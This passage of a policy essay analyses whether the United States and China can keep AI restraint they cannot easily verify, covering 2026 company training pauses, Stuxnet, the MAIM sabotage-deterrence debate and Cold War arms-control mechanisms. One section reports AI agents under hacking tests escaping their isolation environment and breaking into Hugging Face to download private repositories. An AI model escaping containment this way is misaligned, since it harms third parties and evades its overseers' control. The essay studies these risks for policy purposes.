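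The reply is persuasive while the race continues. It also answers part of Arnold's first point, since a good algorithm usually yields more when a developer has more chips to run it on. But the reply would become weaker if restraint succeeded. If every known developer stopped at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a secret project with 100,000 H100s could pass them all in about five months, and each year better algorithms would reduce the number of chips it needed. Size therefore protects an agreement best when the limit is recent and close to the largest runs anyone can carry out.

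### The company pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some of their training. OpenAI (2026), in *Path to Astra*, said it had stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic (2026), in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, said it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering other training and testing of its most capable models and their use of tools.

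These pauses were company safety measures, and neither company made its pause conditional on the other's. The public learned what had stopped, and for how long, mainly from the companies themselves, which illustrates the United Nations paper's argument that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

Satellites would have been little help in checking the companies' claims, because both companies kept serving customers, and chips freed from training could have moved to other work and produced the same heat. To check the claims properly, an outsider would have needed computer logs or honest accounts from staff. There is some reason to believe the companies, since employees could have exposed a false claim and lying would have carried legal and commercial risks. A secret state project would face less of that pressure.

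Outsiders could confirm a delay in release more easily. Late that September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Anyone could check whether the model went on sale, but it already existed, and customers could not tell how OpenAI was using it internally.

In October OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by another unreleased model (The Next Web, 2026). Many came with proofs that a computer could check, so mathematicians could test some of the model's abilities without access to it. The manuscripts did not show how much computing power the model had needed, when its training had finished or what else it was doing. A state developing such a model in breach of an understanding would have strong reason to keep its manuscripts secret too.

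## Covert sabotage of AI projects

A state that cannot tell whether a rival has stopped training AI models may decide to damage the rival's computers. Restraint over AI therefore has to cover both racing ahead and attacking the other side's projects. A state that suspects its rival of racing in secret has a motive for sabotage, and sabotage gives the rival a reason to hide its work and speed it up. No public evidence shows that a state has wrecked a rival's AI project. The closest precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged the machines Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz.

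### What Stuxnet achieved

*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015) reprints a New York Times account of the Stuxnet operation, in which participants trace it to 2006 and say the United States and Israel made the worm. The two countries wanted the damage to look like ordinary failure. No two attacks were exactly alike, and operators in the control room saw nothing wrong during an attack. *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2013) reports that an early version was apparently active by late 2007. That version could have damaged many machines without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious.

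The machines were centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that often broke without sabotage. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials close to the IAEA who said that up to 10 per cent might fail in a normal year, or as many as 870 of the 8,692 installed at the peak. Around the start of 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 within a few months, slightly more than the most it would normally lose in a year.

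Even this was not proof, because Albright and colleagues could not rule out a batch of badly made centrifuges. Three years after the worm's discovery, Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* still described the outcome as unclear, because nobody outside Iran knew how many of the plant's controllers the worm had infected. The New York Times account also dates the loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges to the summer of 2010, months later than the inspectors' figures suggest.

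Estimates of the delay vary too. In WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), the reporter David Sanger says the official internal American estimate was 18 months to two years, but that some outside experts thought Iran had recovered fairly quickly. The Belfer Center's *Diplomacy and Sanctions, Yes* puts the delay at about a year. According to Iran Times, the Institute for Science and International Security concluded in February 2011 that the worm had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of low-enriched uranium. These estimates partly measure different things, since a plant can fall behind its expansion plans while its stock of uranium keeps rising. The lost machines may have mattered more than their number suggests, because Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 in all.

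Some of the delay happened because the Iranians didn't know what was happening. According to Sanger, they fired people and took working centrifuges offline while they looked for the cause.

The Iranians might have remained unaware of the sabotage for longer if a programming error had not let the worm spread beyond Natanz in the summer of 2010, about two and a half years after the early version became active. That November, Iran's president said that hostile software had damaged a limited number of centrifuges. Security companies around the world studied the worm but could not establish who had written it. Many people suspected the United States and Israel, but the participants' account did not appear until June 2012, and the American government had still not admitted responsibility.

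President Obama ordered the attacks to continue after the Stuxnet worm escaped. Iran kept enriching, and its own hackers became more active. American officials blamed Iran for an attack in August 2012 that wiped tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and prosecutors later charged seven Iranians with disrupting the websites of American banks from late 2011. These attacks might have happened even without Stuxnet. It is also unclear how much the sabotage contributed to Iran's decision to accept limits on enrichment in 2015. The worm had delayed the program somewhat but had not ended the dispute over it, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Natanz.

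Stuxnet is an imperfect guide to a contest between the United States and China. In 2013, the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that operations like Stuxnet slightly strengthen powerful states against weaker ones, and are most attractive when deterrence is intact. The United States and Israel could attack secretly with little fear that Iran would respond with war. China could do the United States far more harm than Iran could, which might deter sabotage but might equally make covert methods more appealing than open ones.

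### What MAIM proposes

In early 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM, the deterrence scheme mentioned in the previous section, in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, later defended it with a colleague. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, rest the argument on four main premises:

- A state with sole access to superintelligence could dominate its rivals, and might even be able to disarm their nuclear forces.
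- Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would not do so.
- The most plausible route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. It could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, or produce a system that nobody controls.
- Rivals are able to interfere, because the most advanced projects need huge data centres and scarce chips, and most developers guard their secrets poorly.

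If all this is true and every government knows it, a state planning a bid for dominance should expect others to wreck the project before it succeeds. Rivals could begin with espionage and covert sabotage, escalate to open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres, and finally turn to hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measures gives the other side a chance to back down.

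IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the prediction that threats or acts of sabotage will stop the United States from developing superintelligence alone from the recommendation that the United States and China should advance slowly together under the continuing threat of sabotage. Readers had tended to merge the two, but the prediction could be right even if the recommendation were unwise. Hendrycks and Khoja defend both and add measures to make the arrangement safer. Governments would discuss which developments would provoke them, avoid fortifying data centres in ways that look like a drastic escalation, and eventually use inspections alongside spying. The arrangement would have to last only some years, until states could move to one they could verify better.

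Under MAIM, rivals therefore give up restraint over sabotage, at least in some circumstances, to enforce restraint over racing.

### Limits that are hard to draw and harder to monitor

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, agrees that states will not stand by while a rival builds it. But in *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI doubts that MAIM gives them a usable limit. A ban on fully automated research would come very late, because a permitted system that writes software could be only a short step from one that improves itself. Developers would also approach the limit gradually, with each model doing slightly more of the research than the last, so no single step would seem to justify an attack.

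Moving the limit to an earlier stage brings other problems. A model that is better at programming is usually also more useful for AI research, whether or not its developer intended that. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and users may find ways to make it more capable after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggested using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but MIRI calls this circular, because the threat is supposed to follow a breach, which the threatening state cannot detect without inspections.

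Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation by themselves is a clear enough limit, and that most projections allow months or years between the start of such research and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise limits. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

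The grid example is weaker than it looks. Rivals may be unsure how large a blackout would bring retaliation, but everyone would notice the blackout. An automated research programme can cross the limit without any outward sign, as the previous section described. Vague threats also did not stop Volt Typhoon, the Chinese hacking group, from entering the networks of American energy companies, apparently to prepare for later disruption. At most, the threats deterred a visible attack, not the hidden preparation for it. In AI, preparation most needs deterring, because a rival may be unable to respond once the work is complete.

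### Sabotage that delays a project without stopping it

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined developer. Companies save copies of a model as they train it, so they can return to the last good one after an attack. Stuxnet seems to have affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, and AI chips are spread over many sites with different owners and equipment. In two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, players representing the United States and China have often sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides continued, but more slowly. MIRI concedes that this is a small sample, and the players do not bear real losses.

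Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a state can rebuild a bombed data centre, move a training run elsewhere or put its chips underground. They contrast this with nuclear retaliation, which deters because both sides are confident it would succeed.

A simple calculation shows how much confidence deterrence might need. Let G be what a state gains over holding back if its bid succeeds, c what it loses if sabotage stops the bid, and s the chance that sabotage does stop it. The bid is not worth making if

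s ≥ G/(G+c)

If G is 10 and c is 1, sabotage has to succeed 91 per cent of the time. If c is also 10, it has to succeed only half the time. The loss, c, may well be small. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, point out that a state which gives up its project in response to a threat loses much the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged. On their reasoning c is close to zero, and a state might as well try unless failure is almost certain. MIRI concludes that MAIM would have to threaten things other than the project, which would raise c but also make war more likely.

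Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway. Threats tied to the riskiest methods would push the state towards safer ones, and protecting a project against attack takes money and time away from research. A state that ignored warnings would also reveal its intentions. They think that in practice no state facing such a response would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences. These points are reasonable, but most of them support a weaker claim than the original, which was that a state had to assume rivals would disable its project before it was nearly finished.

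Delaying a rival can still matter if its lead is short. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States when they wrote. If China could delay American work by a year while its own continued, it would be ahead. Sabotage might therefore keep one country from having superintelligence alone, even if it cannot prevent superintelligence altogether. But the sabotage would look much the same whether the saboteur wanted to preserve a balance or to win, and the victim would have strong reason to assume it wanted to win.

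### Escalation and attacks on the innocent

The RAND researchers worry most about war. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats their argument that there would be no clear moment when a rival's project became dangerous. Each side would have to watch the other obsessively, and might start a war over signs that turned out to mean little. The difficulty of observing AI progress, which Jason Ross Arnold raises as an objection (see the previous section), adds to this danger.

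Even good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that a rival runs a forbidden project in one year out of twenty. Suppose also that intelligence agencies report it in 80 per cent of those years, and wrongly report one in 10 per cent of the others. The chance that a given report is true is then

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

A government that attacked after every report would be attacking a rival that had kept to the limit seven times out of ten.

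Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor intelligence and sudden advances make conflict more likely, but regard both as features of any race to superintelligence. They argue that states would be afraid and would consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They think an agreed escalation ladder and better inspection should make the first attack smaller and less likely to be a mistake. They reject RAND's description of the threat of sabotage as coercive because they consider an attempt at total dominance the real aggression.

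How far this reply succeeds depends on what states would otherwise do. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments now see training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. The threat of retaliation, they add, might also deter the saboteur. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack, and China might rather risk American dominance than nuclear retaliation. If they are right, restraint over sabotage already has some support, which MAIM would weaken. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and they compare this to nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. But attitudes may change faster in some governments than in others, and a state that acted on the new view would look like an aggressor to one that still held the old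 view.

The two sides also disagree about protecting data centres. Under MAIM, each project should stay exposed to attack, so that no state can race ahead while protected from sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND paper, instead proposes making the AI industry more resilient to discourage attacks. Leaving a project exposed reassures a rival that fears a breakout but may tempt one that wants to get ahead, and the owner cannot easily tell which kind of rival it faces.

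### Threats need publicity and sabotage needs secrecy

Deterrence depends on what the target expects to happen. An engineer who blames a broken centrifuge on a bad part has no reason to stop enriching uranium, so while Stuxnet remained secret, it could slow Iran down but not deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", because the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if no one can trace a particular attack.

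A government can announce a general policy of sabotage while hiding individual operations. It could say that it would disrupt any automated research programme, then refuse to comment when one ran into trouble. But the developer also has to believe that the government can carry out the sabotage. A covert capability is hard to demonstrate without revealing the weakness it exploits, which the developer would then repair. Missiles do not have this drawback, since a rival can see them and still be unable to protect a large data centre from them. Threats therefore become more convincing higher up the escalation ladder, but also more dangerous to carry out.

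The exposure of Stuxnet illustrates both effects. Iran learned what to look for. According to the Belfer Center article, Iran's leaders also learned that the United States and Israel were deep inside the programme and had probably recruited some of its workers. That knowledge may have made them doubt that they could ever build a bomb undisturbed. The worm's creators did not intend this effect, which resulted from an error in the code.

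Punishment must also depend on what the target does. Baliga and colleagues showed with their model that a state is not deterred by a risk it runs even when it holds back. A developer that suspects sabotage behind every setback, including setbacks in permitted work, has little reason to think that a pause would bring relief, while one that never suspects sabotage does not know it is being punished. Covert sabotage restrains a project only in the fairly narrow range of cases where the developer links its failures to the specific activity its rival wants stopped.

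Restraint over sabotage does depend on attribution, because a victim cannot retaliate against an unknown saboteur. A third country might damage both leading countries' projects and let them blame each other. Hendrycks and Khoja expect countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, to want to disrupt the leaders or steal their models. Their answer on attribution may therefore help to preserve restraint over racing, but it weakens restraint over sabotage.

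In April 2025, MIRI asked why no threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress were visible yet, apart from export controls. Successful covert sabotage would leave little evidence, so its apparent absence doesn't show that none has happened. The lack of open threats is more informative, because a government that relied on deterrence would have to warn its rival, at least privately, and private warnings between great powers often leak.

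### Can a developer tell a failed run from an attacked one?

Large training runs are often interrupted. Meta's run for Llama 3 had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or just under eight a day. If a saboteur had caused one more each day, the total would have been about 473. When interruptions are independent of one another, chance typically moves a total of that size by about 20 in either direction, so the extra 54 would have stood out by the end of the run. The sabotage would not have stood out after a week, because seven interruptions more than the expected 54 is within the normal range. Even at the end of the run, a developer could notice the excess only if it knew the usual rate, which nobody does for a new type of chip or a much larger cluster.

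MIRI thinks developers would probably notice interference with a model during training, because they measure its performance so closely. But they would still have to find the cause. Engineers can rerun the faulty stretch on other machines. If the problem disappears, they will suspect the hardware, and if it comes back, they will suspect the code or the data. Neither result shows intent, because an error that an employee planted in the code can be identical to an accidental one. A finished model that performs worse than expected is even weaker evidence of sabotage, because developers are bad at predicting their models' abilities.

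Proof that an attack caused a failure usually has to come from something other than the failure itself, such as unfamiliar software, a suspicious login or an informant. In Iran's case it came largely from foreign companies, which could examine the worm because it had spread beyond its target. A government running a secret AI project could not ask such companies for help without admitting that the project existed. Secrecy would also make real sabotage harder to recognise and make it easier to suspect sabotage where there was none.

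### Intrusions that no government ordered

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform widely used for sharing AI models and data, reported an intrusion before OpenAI, the company responsible, knew that it was involved. OpenAI had been testing several models' hacking abilities internally, with reduced safeguards, when its AI agents escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face. The agents were inside the platform's systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*.

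Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI, the company responsible, detected suspicious activity on 19 July, informed Hugging Face the next day, four days after the disclosure, and told the public on 21 July. That was very quick compared with the years that Stuxnet took. But even though OpenAI controlled the agents and had their records, it did not notice anything wrong until six days after the intrusion ended. A foreign government investigating from outside would have had much less evidence. In another case that year, Australia learned of an intrusion into Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, only after months.

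If the agents had entered a Chinese developer's training cluster instead, the trail would have led to a leading American AI company. Officials in Washington might have truthfully denied any involvement, but China's leaders would have had no quick way to check. Under MAIM, they could have mistaken the accident for a deliberate warning. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that when other communication fails, a state can use a small early attack to signal that a rival has crossed a line. Wildeford and Delaney had asked whom a state should punish if a swarm of AI systems with no clear operator attacked it. A comment under their article objected that MAIM concerns attacks on AI projects, not attacks by AI. The Hugging Face incident weakens that distinction, because AI agents attacked an AI company.

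It has also become easier to mistake a deliberate break-in for an accident. Before 2026, a government that blamed a break-in on a test that had got out of hand would have met with disbelief. Now it can point to a documented case. OpenAI's explanation was fairly credible because the company came forward itself, accepted the embarrassment and published a technical report in late August. A state could support the same excuse by handing over its own agents' records, but those would reveal what its AI systems can do and whom it had been testing them against. An innocent government might well refuse to release them for the same reasons as a guilty one.

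## What makes hard-to-observe restraint last longer

Rivals can seldom make a hidden act visible, but they can choose which act to restrain, where to set the limit and how to react to a suspicious sign. The United States and the Soviet Union tried several of these approaches in the 1970s, when they limited missiles without inspectors. The United States and China reached their first understandings on AI under President Trump in 2026, but these use few of them.

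### Restrain a visible stand-in

If rivals can hide an act, they can instead limit something the act requires that is easier to see, so that each side is more likely to notice a breach. Sidney Graybeal, a former American arms control official, gave an example in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Around 1966, he said, American planners turned from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, because satellites and other remote sensors could monitor launchers more easily. The 1972 agreements on missile defences and offensive missiles, known together as SALT I, followed this approach.

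Visibility also made it pointless to hide small failures. By early 1976 the Soviet Union had to dismantle 51 old launchers to make room for new ones on submarines, and it was late with 41 of them. It admitted this before the Americans complained. It also agreed to the American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until it had caught up on the dismantling.

A stand-in fails when it no longer tracks what it stands for, as launcher counts stopped tracking warhead numbers once each missile could carry several. Data centres could stand in for training runs, but better training methods let the same data centre produce a more capable model every year. A limit on data centres would therefore need regular tightening, and the rivals would have to bargain again each time.

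### Set the limit well above the detection threshold

A ban on acts too small to identify leads to disputes like the one over Lop Nur. If the limit is set well above the detection threshold, every breach is large enough to notice and trivial events raise no suspicion. But each side may then do anything below the limit, however useful it is.

Even then, noticing an act is easier than measuring it, which is why the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests still led to accusations.

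States can allow for errors in their estimates by complaining only about clear excesses. Suppose that outsiders' estimates of a training run's size are typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If they complain whenever an estimate is above the limit, they will wrongly object to half of all runs exactly at the limit. If they complain only when an estimate is more than twice the limit, they will object to about 4 per cent of those runs and still catch 84 per cent of runs at three times the limit. But they will catch only about a quarter of runs at 1.5 times the limit, so this approach works only if a modest excess brings little advantage.

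### Ask quickly and punish slowly

A government that reacts slowly to a doubtful signal lowers the chance that a false alarm will end restraint. The students in the laboratory experiments did much the same when they forgave a partner's first defection. In 1975 the United States investigated signs that the Soviet Union had blinded American satellites, possibly with lasers. Analysts traced the signs to several large fires along broken gas pipelines. If the United States had retaliated at once, it would have punished the Soviet Union for an industrial accident.

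A state can also respond to a violation proportionately. The Soviet Union once reported that it had dismantled some surplus test launchers by the agreed procedure, but it had not fully done so. The launchers had no strategic value, so the United States complained only that the report was inaccurate.

Patience fails against a rival that needs only a short time to gain a decisive advantage. It can also look like indifference. Graybeal argued that the United States should raise a doubt as soon as it had established the facts, because delay bred suspicion and could encourage Moscow to test American resolve. A government can follow this advice and still be patient if it has a channel for questioning its rival early and postpones any punishment.

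### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972. It had an American and a Soviet commissioner, each with a staff, and met in Geneva at least twice a year. It could discuss "situations which may be considered ambiguous" as well as alleged breaches, so a government could raise a doubt without making an accusation. Its proceedings were private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them.

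In 1973 the United States saw the Soviet Union building silos of an unfamiliar design. If they were for missiles, they broke the ban on new launchers. Soviet officials said they were hardened launch-control posts. American intelligence gradually came to the same conclusion, and the United States closed the matter in early 1977.

The Soviet Union also complained about the shelters that American crews put over missile silos during building work. The United States said the shelters kept out the weather, but Moscow said they hid the silos from its satellites. In 1977 the Americans cut the shelters' size by almost half. Time's *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics* (1978) reported that this had satisfied Moscow, but according to a later State Department account, the Soviet side kept objecting, and in May 1979 the United States stopped using the shelters. If the American explanation was true, the United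 States gave up an innocent practice because its rival could not distinguish it from cheating.

A private channel also lets a state stop an activity without admitting to it. The United States asked why the Soviet Union seemed to be using an air-defence radar to track ballistic missiles, which might have been a step towards a forbidden missile defence. Soviet officials denied any forbidden test, but the activity stopped soon afterwards.

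The commission could not settle the dispute over the SS-19, a new Soviet missile. The 1972 agreement barred the two countries from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but it did not define "heavy". On the last day of the negotiations the United States announced its own definition, which the Soviet Union rejected. The SS-19 was much larger than earlier light missiles, and the Americans raised the issue in early 1975. Both sides knew what had been built, so the commission had no facts to clear up. They passed the question to the negotiators of the next treaty, SALT II, who agreed in 1979 to define "heavy" by weight, but the United States never ratified that treaty.

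Praise for the commission comes largely from people with a stake in it. Graybeal had been the American commissioner, and the State Department published its account while the Carter administration was seeking Senate approval for SALT II. An aide to a sceptical senator had called an earlier version "a real whitewash", according to Time. But the commission outlasted one of the agreements it served. The limits on offensive missiles expired in October 1977, and both governments continued to observe them as a matter of tacit restraint.

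Privacy made candour easier, but it left the public unable to judge whether the commission was working. The arrangement also depended on both governments wanting to use it. Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, describes how the first Reagan administration played down the commission's role and how public accusations of cheating made useful discussion harder. By 1985 President Reagan was reporting a "pattern of Soviet non-compliance" to Congress (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*). Unresolved complaints don't always lead to such accusations. Some American complaints about Russia were still unresolved when a later treaty, START, expired in 2009, but the chief American negotiator, who was defending START's successor in the Senate, said they had never amounted to charges of cheating (The Moscow Times, *U.S. Says START Spats Didn't Include Cheating*, 2010).

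A channel like this cannot replace independent evidence. The Americans could believe the Soviet explanation of the silos because they could check it themselves. Graybeal warned that Moscow might use the commission to learn how much American intelligence could see, and he thought Soviet uncertainty about this was among the best deterrents to cheating. Similarly, a state that asks about a rival's hidden data centre reveals that it has found it.

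### Let third parties attribute

A neutral investigator can help a victim identify the culprit and convince other governments. In the earlier example, each of the five stages from effect to punishment succeeds 80 per cent of the time. An investigator who always named the right culprit and produced convincing evidence would raise the chance of punishment from about a third to about half.

Third parties have helped most with evidence that anyone can collect, such as the seismic signal from Lop Nur or Stuxnet's code, though they settled neither case. Security companies are often based in one of the rival countries, which gives the other a reason to dismiss their findings. In AI, outsiders could probably do more to trace sabotage, which leaves code on a victim's computers, than to expose a secret training run.

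### Shrink the gain from breakout

Making cheating less rewarding can let restraint survive poorer monitoring, whereas the other remedies mostly improve what a rival can learn. The superpowers partly reduced the reward by putting missiles on submarines, since a few hidden launchers would not then have let either side disarm the other. Secrecy also reduces the gain from cheating. Graybeal pointed out that a hidden weapons programme is likely to be slower and costlier, and that its weapons may be less reliable because engineers cannot test them properly.

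A state worried about a rival's AI breakout could likewise protect its nuclear forces and computer networks against AI-assisted attack, but this would also make its own bid for dominance safer. The leading country also has to aim for less than dominance. But on 20 November 2026 Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins," using his administration's name for AI, short for "super intelligence" (Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Four days earlier the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents abroad. Such limits make a Chinese breakout less likely, but they may make Beijing think an American one is more likely.

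### What the United States and China have agreed on AI

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. Officials met before Xi's September visit to Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a communication channel for incidents.

Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) had reported the preparatory talks a few days earlier. China confirmed both steps in almost the same words as the Americans, but wrote "AI" where they wrote "SI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House did not say what would count as an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). It was also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

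In November the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the channel would let the US and China promptly warn each other of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). According to Mint, he added that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

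Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found that no written statement from the talks included this. In its own account, China spoke of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed on a narrower rule, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

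| What they agreed | What a breach would look like | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | A government keeps quiet about a serious incident | The other side, if the incident reaches its computers; otherwise only insiders |
| Dialogue | A government stops attending, or attends and holds back what it knows | Everyone in the first case, perhaps nobody in the second |
| Humans in military decisions | An AI system launches a major operation that no person approved | A few people in the armed forces responsible |

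The military understanding is the only one of the three that limits conduct, and it is the hardest to check, because a missile looks the same on radar whether a person or a program ordered the launch. Its terms are also loose. Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another only of major operations, and it is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or just the whole operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. A person might then approve every strike without really deciding anything, and even an inspector with the computer logs would struggle to call that a breach.

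Trump and Xi agreed that humans would stay in charge of military AI, but neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The understanding may hold anyway, because governments have their own reasons to keep control of their forces. But Liao says China's army wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies, and the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, so both governments may be tempted to hand more decisions to AI.

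### Reporting accidents and limiting conduct

The superpowers handled these two tasks separately. A 1971 agreement required each to warn the other of nuclear accidents that might start a war, while SALT I limited what they could build. The AI channel resembles the 1971 agreement. It could prevent false alarms, for example if an accident like the Hugging Face intrusion hit a Chinese laboratory. A warning sent before the victim found the intrusion would be much more believable than an excuse afterwards. But OpenAI was slow to notice what its agents had done, and a government can pass on a warning only after the company has reported the accident.

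Bessent described a channel that lets a government report an incident, but he did not mention a right to question the other side's conduct, which was the main use of the Standing Consultative Commission. The dialogue might come to include such questions. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for the two governments to form a habit of talking before they need it, as the superpowers did through the commission's regular sessions. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, values talks for showing where China is going with AI, but also mentioned learning its vulnerabilities and how to exploit them (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials will say less if they expect the talks to be used to find such vulnerabilities.

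Military contacts have continued. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). In early December, a memorandum on preventing military accidents was still unfinished, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, the declaration they had signed with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen covered nuclear risks, fuel supplies and international courts. It did not include the AI understanding. Neither government is known to have published terms for the incident channel since September.

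Neither the United States nor China has committed to slowing AI development. Bessent said the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump has said he would accept "reasonable" rules but none that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. In early December, Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for a slower pace, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. The experts do not speak for Beijing, though one, Gao Wen, sits on a national advisory committee on AI. Another, Gong Ke, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, where airlines must meet safety standards and report incidents but don't have to fly less.
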